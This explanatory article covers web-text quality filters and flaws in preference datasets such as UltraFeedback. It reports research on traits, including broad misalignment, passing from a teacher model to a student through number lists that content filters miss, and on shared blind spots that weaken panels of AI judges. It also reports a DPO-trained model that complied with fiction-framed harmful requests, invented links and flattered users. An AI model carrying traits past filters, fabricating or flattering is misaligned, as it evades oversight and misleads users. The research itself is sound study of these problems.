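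In another test, Nait Saada and colleagues checked whether training on higher-scoring text made models better at predicting lower-scoring text. It generally did when they created bad text by scrambling the words of ordinary documents, but not when a quality classifier defined good and bad. They conclude that the classifier's score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of general quality, and that filtering is most useful for removing bad pages, not for selecting a small set of the best ones. But DCLM's gains from keeping only the top 10% are some evidence for stricter filtering, at least for developers who care mainly about DCLM's benchmarks.

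### How far different filters agree

The ranking of text seems to depend little on which model supplies the ratings. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) trained classifiers on ratings from Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, and their rank correlations were above 0.87. But the Gemma-based classifier consistently gave the highest scores, and the Llama-based one gave the lowest on average, so the same cut-off would keep different amounts of text depending on the classifier. Developers can avoid this by keeping a fixed percentage of the text instead.

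Changing the definition of quality matters more. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier and a DCLM-based one on the same Common Crawl snapshot and listed the 1,000 most common web domains in each selection. Only 368 appeared in both lists. This shows that the two classifiers draw on quite different parts of the web, but it doesn't measure how many pages they share, because they can choose different pages from the same website.

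In *SmolLM2* (2025), a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another set of science questions, while one trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. A mixture of the two with 60% FineWeb-Edu came close to the better result on nearly all of these tests. Combining filters can thus recover pages that one filter rejects, provided the other keeps them.

### Dialects, subjects, writing styles and languages

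Penedo and colleagues measured their models' perplexity on text from many sources, which gives a rough picture of what FineWeb-Edu lacks. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| General web pages (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 | +23% |
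| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

The filter reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel. It made the models better at predicting research papers, although the prompt was meant to stop Llama favouring them. The models got much worse at predicting both groups of tweets, so part of the decline comes from removing informal writing in general. The decline was greater for tweets in African American English, which the FineWeb model already predicted less well.

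*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) searched 12 public datasets for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. A dialect classifier found it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The paper also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents that the classifier had labeled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the African American Language documents.

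These results depend on a dialect classifier that was trained on tweets and often made mistakes on web pages. Native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the C4 documents they checked, depending on how confident the classifier was. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. The thirtyfold difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu therefore probably overstates how much real dialect was lost, though the perplexities for tweets also suggest a loss.

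Annotators judged about a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 to be stereotypical, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Keeping more dialect text is therefore not enough by itself, and Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of the dialect in choosing the sources.

Changing a page's style can move it across the cut-off even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the abstract) went from rejected to accepted at the cut-off of 3, a large share for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's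 text. The rewriting had a larger average effect on two other classifiers.

Some of the increase may be deserved, since Llama's prompt rewards clear organisation and rewriting can make a page easier to follow. To check Llama's ratings, the researchers asked students to rate 100 pages with the same prompt, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower. These pages' scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may not apply to ordinary pages. It is also unclear whether following human ratings would produce better models, because *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality had limited value for choosing training data.

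Rules designed for English can fail in other languages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) gives two examples. C4's filter rejects lines that don't end in English punctuation, and the filter for DeepMind's Gopher model requires common English words. The paper's method instead favours text that remains in several independently filtered datasets. This method needs no language-specific rules, but it can't recover a page that is missing from all of those datasets.

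FineWeb-Edu's definition of quality has also spread beyond English. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reused FineWeb-Edu's prompt to rate 500,000 German documents with a newer Llama model, then trained a classifier to filter the rest. German developers who use such data get a selection weighted toward school-level teaching material, although this project also rated coherence and information value.

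### What later users can repair

A developer's options for undoing a filter depend mainly on whether the original text is still available. The FineWeb release includes the full dataset, FineWeb-Edu, and a version of FineWeb-Edu with a cut-off of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Developers who want the borderline pages back can use that version. Those who reject Llama's definition of quality can train another classifier and run it over FineWeb, if they have enough compute.

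FineWeb is also missing some pages, because its creators removed those that looked insufficiently English or broke rules about punctuation and repetition. Recovering them requires an earlier, less filtered source. *DataComp-LM* released a pool of 240 trillion tokens without any quality filtering, and RedPajama-V2 attaches the results of several filters to unfiltered text, so users can set their own cut-offs without scoring everything again. *Gaperon* trained a classifier on its own ratings and selected 651 billion tokens of English from another large web collection. Test models did about as well with this text as with FineWeb-Edu.

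Without the original text, a developer can still give more weight to the kinds of page that survived in small numbers. But calculating OpenAI's weights requires at least a sample of the unfiltered data, and the weights correct only the differences that the classifier used to calculate them can detect. Weighting also can't restore variety. FineWeb-Edu contains 15,907 documents labelled African American Language, and each would have to count about 30 times to bring them back to their share in FineWeb. The model would train on the same documents repeatedly, and they would still be the ones that most resembled teaching material.

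If a filter rejects every page of a certain kind, later users can't restore that kind by reweighting the pages that remain. Developers can avoid this by making the selection partly random. Nait Saada and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers did something similar, drawing pages at random with a preference for high scores. If a filter randomly keeps one in 20 low-scoring pages and its developers publish that rate, a later user can count each of these pages 20 times to roughly restore the original proportions, though with less variety than the full text.

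Restoring text from other sources may also lower benchmark scores. When *DataComp-LM* replaced a third of the training data with material from Wikipedia, books and similar collections, the 22-task average rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM. A developer who wants a model to understand everyday speech or more dialects would need to measure those abilities directly, because a benchmark of exam questions would mostly show the drop in exam performance.

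## Shared preference datasets and errors that models have in common

Unlike a web filter's mistakes, which leave gaps in a dataset, a mistake in a preference dataset stays there as a wrong label and pushes any model trained on that pair towards the worse response. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score about 256,000 responses, and researchers still use those scores to train language models and reward models and to judge the results. One of GPT-4's errors can therefore enter the same experiment at several points.

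### How GPT-4 scored the responses

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 itself and included several sizes of Llama 2, so that a writing style wouldn't always go with the same level of quality. GPT-4 then scored the responses in two ways:

- For the aspect scores, it received all four responses to a prompt together. It rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written standard and giving reasons.
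- For the overall score, it received one response at a time, wrote a critique and gave a single number up to 10.

The aspect scores seem to be better than the overall scores. A reward model trained with the aspect scores predicted 65.2% of human choices on WebGPT, a set of comparisons not used in its training, while one trained with the overall scores predicted 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's scoring standards were less consistent when it had no other response to compare with.

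Most people nevertheless train on UltraFeedback-binarized, a version that uses the overall score. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), it labels the response with the highest overall score as preferred and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. This discards the size of the gap, so a pair scored 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair scored 3 and 2.

To check GPT-4's judgement, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (54.7% to 58.1%). Guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether GPT-4's errors are random or whether it makes the same kind of mistake across all 64,000 of UltraFeedback's prompts.

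GPT-4 may have had a blind spot in coding, mathematics and logic, where it recorded fewer ties and more losses for the researchers' own models than the students did. An expert who worked out the correct answers sided with the students. The expert's percentages are all multiples of one-nineteenth, so this sample was probably small.

### Errors that users found later

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found a more obvious fault by sorting the preferred responses by score and reading the top ones. Some had an overall score of 10 but a harsh critique. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, or 3% of the prompts if each example has its own prompt. Binarization makes this fault as damaging as possible, because a bad response with a score of 10 will nearly always become the preferred one. Argilla used the aspect scores instead to build its own version of the dataset.

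The prompts also caused a problem, because Cui and colleagues had included questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, the user natolambert warned the operators of a public leaderboard that this had probably inflated the scores of models trained on the dataset, such as Zephyr-7B-beta. Comparing two such models on TruthfulQA wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would have the same advantage.

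The dataset is more widely known than its faults. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) describes UltraFeedback's labels as human preferences, although GPT-4 produced them. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of training with noisy labels, uses the binarized labels as provided and then swaps up to 30% of the pairs at random. Its results at 0% therefore include any errors already in the labels. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, swapping a random 20% would make 26% wrong (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Random swaps also can't reproduce the systematic errors caused by a model's blind spot.

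### One reward model as judge and as true reward

Two of the main studies of preference training use both UltraFeedback and the reward model ArmoRM. Gao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and used ArmoRM as the judge in most of their experiments on difficult pairs. Razin and colleagues took their training prompts from UltraFeedback and relabelled its pairs with ArmoRM, which they used as the true reward.

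Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how ArmoRM works. It first predicts 19 separate ratings for a response, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. It then combines them:

score = Σ gₖ (rₖ − λₖ v)

Here rₖ is the k-th rating and v is the verbosity rating. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights gₖ, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra. Each λₖ is set so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with verbosity over a reference dataset. UltraFeedback supplied data for the ratings, the gating network and the verbosity correction.

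| Part of ArmoRM | What UltraFeedback contributed |
|---|---|
| Underlying language model | Part of the training data of the earlier reward model that Wang and colleagues started from |
| The 19 ratings | 5 of the ratings, and 240,000 of about 585,000 rated examples |
| Gating network | 340,000 of about 1 million preference pairs |
| Verbosity correction | The whole reference dataset |

This matters less than it might seem for Razin and colleagues, whose argument is about how quickly a policy can raise a fixed true reward. A biased scorer can serve as that reward as well as a fair one. Their experiment can't show that people would prefer the resulting responses, but they repeated it with a different substitute for human judgement.

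The overlap matters more for Gao and colleagues because their method drops the pairs that conflict most with the rest of the dataset. ArmoRM learned much of the dataset's usual pattern from the same ratings, so it might reward a policy for following that pattern more closely, whether or not the responses were better. Gao and colleagues confirmed their main result with the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark's own judge, but that judge was a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels. They also included a baseline in which ArmoRM corrected the labels, even though it had partly learned from those ratings.

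Other papers contain similar circular evaluations. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback as the true reward, and also drew its supposedly unfamiliar test prompts from UltraFeedback. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used ArmoRM both to create the training preferences and to score the trained policies.

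Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five preference datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*, using what they call an independent reward model. It scored the "preferred" response higher in only 70% to 80% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and three of the others. But Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had trained this reward model for *RLHF Workflow* on the open datasets they could collect, including UltraFeedback. That training should, if anything, have raised the agreement, so a truly independent model might disagree with even more of the labels. Djuhera and colleagues report a similar outcome with a second reward model. Wang and colleagues later built ArmoRM on a Llama 3 8B reward model from the *RLHF Workflow* project.

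According to *Helpful or Safe?*, its Skywork reward model was not trained on UltraFeedback. On 500 random pairs, this model agreed with 73.0% of the labels, and ArmoRM agreed with 74.6%. The difference is within sampling error, which suggests that ArmoRM's earlier exposure to the dataset adds little to its agreement with the labels. This doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the Skywork model may have learned similar preferences from other data.

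The same study also scored the pairs with ArmoRM's safety rating alone, which agreed with 45.2% of the labels, slightly less than chance. The study concludes that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That may be so, but Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety-oriented prompts, and a safety rating gives little basis for choosing between two responses to a harmless prompt. Agreement could be close to 50% because the data mix a few real conflicts between helpfulness and safety with many comparisons where safety is irrelevant.

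### Data that outlast the model that chose them

Researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier in active learning, where a model picks the examples that people should label next, usually the ones it is least certain about. Because labels are expensive, the dataset tends to stay in use after a newer model has replaced the one that chose it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested the effect of this reuse in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019). They let one model choose the examples for tasks such as classifying sentences and finding names in text, then trained a different kind of model on the result.

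The successor model did not consistently do better than it would have with the same number of randomly chosen examples. Even when the same model chose the data and learned from it, the benefit varied from task to task. These models were small by current standards, and they were choosing which examples to label, not which labels were right. But the practical difficulty is the same, since the people who inherit the dataset can't ask for the examples that the first model did not select.

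Preference datasets now combine two kinds of dependence, one on the system that selects the comparisons and one on the model that judges them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to pick which two responses to each prompt to compare, and a large language model then decides which is better. Anyone who reuses such a dataset inherits both the selection of pairs and the language model's judgments.

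### Whether several scoring models remove blind spots

An obvious remedy is to score every example with several models and drop it if any of them rates it as bad. Suppose five scoring models each miss 10% of the bad examples. If their misses are independent, all five will miss only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of the bad examples, so 10 out of a million remain. But if all five miss the same examples, 100,000 remain, as many as with a single model.

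Partial overlap in the models' errors is nearly as bad as complete overlap. Suppose five models each miss 10% of the bad examples. They share a blind spot covering 5% of the bad examples and make independent mistakes on the rest, so each misses about 5.3% of the rest. The share of bad examples that all five miss is then 5% plus less than one in a million. A sixth model with the same blind spot would catch almost none of these.

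The rule also discards good examples. If each of the five wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the others, only 59% remain. Majority voting keeps more good examples, but it lets through 0.86% of the bad ones even when the misses are independent.

How far real models' errors overlap is an empirical question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy:

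similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full version uses the models' probabilities, but yes-or-no answers are enough to show the idea. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 92%, the similarity is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. They are then both wrong on 6% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

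Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that language model judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A team that replaces a panel of judges with stronger models may therefore find that each judge makes fewer errors but the remaining errors overlap more.

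In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Choosing scoring models from different families is still sensible, but it gives less protection against shared errors than the number of families suggests.

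The 60% figure can't be used directly in the five-scorer calculation, which requires the share of bad examples that all the models miss. A correlation between exam answers also isn't a correlation between quality ratings. For UltraFeedback, the figures in *Helpful or Safe?* at least limit how many labels two reward models could both have rejected. The Skywork model rejected 27.0% of the labels and ArmoRM 25.4%, so both would reject about 7% if their objections were unrelated and 25.4% if they overlapped as much as possible. The pairs that both reject are the obvious ones for a person to read first. This check misses pairs where all the reward models make the same mistake as GPT-4, however many models are used.

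### Traits that pass through content filters

Training examples can sometimes pass on a trait even when nothing in their content would lower their quality score. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

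The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while control models almost never did.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly disappeared when they didn't. This counts against the idea that the numbers contained a hidden message, since a different model should have been able to read that too. Putting the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training on them didn't pass on the trait either.

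A short calculation shows why the base model matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a small change δ to those parameters gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the change shifts the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student trains to match that output under squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

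δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting parameters has different derivatives, so the guarantee does not hold. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for one small training step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the proof explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

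A score based only on content will be the same for these number lists as for harmless ones. No single score would be right for every model, because the same file changes one model's behaviour but not another's. To judge the risk, a developer needs to know which model wrote the data and whether the target model shares its base model. Influence scores may have an advantage here because they use gradients from the target's own parameters, where the effect arises.

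UltraFeedback contains responses from the chat versions of Llama 2, so training a Llama 2 model on it meets the condition of a shared base model. Whether anything transfers in that case is unknown. Cloud and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on the output of one teacher, not DPO on responses from 17 models.

### Scores that need no target model

If models share blind spots, one reply is to stop using them as scorers. The KAIROS method of Zhu and colleagues compares each training example with a trusted clean sample:

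score(x) = average similarity of x to the clean sample − average similarity of x to the other training data

An example with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.4 and looks worth keeping, while one with averages of 0.3 and 0.5 scores −0.2. The formula needs no training run, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it closely matches how removing the example changes the distance between the two datasets. In one of their tests, 99 of the 100 top-scoring points were correct, compared with 60 for an earlier method. Correctness was judged by the distance, not by how well a model performs after training.

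KAIROS calculates its score without the target model, but the score still depends on the choice of clean sample and the definition of similarity. Good text of a kind missing from the clean sample will score poorly. For text, measuring similarity usually means comparing representations produced by a language model, so the score also depends on that model. If its representations don't distinguish sound arguments from fluent but bad ones, KAIROS's scores won't either.

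The third dependence is the most relevant to preference data. Comparing inputs can't detect a wrong label, so KAIROS adds a second term, which uses a classifier trained on the clean sample. With two possible labels, the term is −√2 times the probability that the classifier gives to the label that the example doesn't have. If the classifier is 90% sure that response A is better, a label favouring A gets −0.14 and a label favouring B gets −1.27.

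A classifier that predicts which response is better is effectively a reward model. If GPT-4 rated its clean sample, the classifier would learn GPT-4's systematic errors and then accept labels that contain them. The method could do better with a few thousand carefully checked human judgements instead, and its dependence on the sample would at least be explicit.

### Inspecting preference data before training

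Another reply is to look at what a dataset will teach before training on it. The interpretability company Goodfire published a method for this in June 2026. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* summarises the work, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the details. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the open set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models:

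1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, and group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response.
3. Within each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep the differences that point the same way in two separate halves of the data.

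A concept that the labels favour should become more common after DPO, and Bhalla and colleagues tested this by training the model. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each concept's frequency changed (R² = 0.9). For particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only 0.1% of the data, R² was 0.58.

The method found faults that would not show up in an average benchmark score. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request because the prompt presented it as fiction, while the rejected one refused. After DPO on Dolci, the model was more likely to answer harmful requests. It also gave more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them made up, and flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reports that Goodfire also tested whether the method could trace a known regression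 to its source.

Unlike a panel of reward models, this approach doesn't need another model to decide which response is better. It shows what the labels reward, and a person decides whether that was intended. But GPT-5-mini wrote the concept descriptions, so a misleading one could cause the person to miss a problem.

The R² of 0.9 is also limited because Bhalla and colleagues used the same autoencoder to predict the changes and to measure them. If the autoencoder has no feature for some behaviour, that behaviour is missing from both the predictions and the measurements, and the fit looks just as good. As a check, they planted traits in 5% of the prompts, including a habit of mentioning goblins, and Goodfire reports that the method found the goblin habit. All the planted traits were visible in the text. A trait carried by lists of numbers would be a harder test, and neither account describes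 one.

The concepts come from a particular model, so the readout is specific to that model, like an influence score. Another model may need its own autoencoder before anyone can rely on the predictions. Faults also can't always be removed once they are found. Goodfire could restore the refusals without losing the gains from DPO, but its interventions only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.
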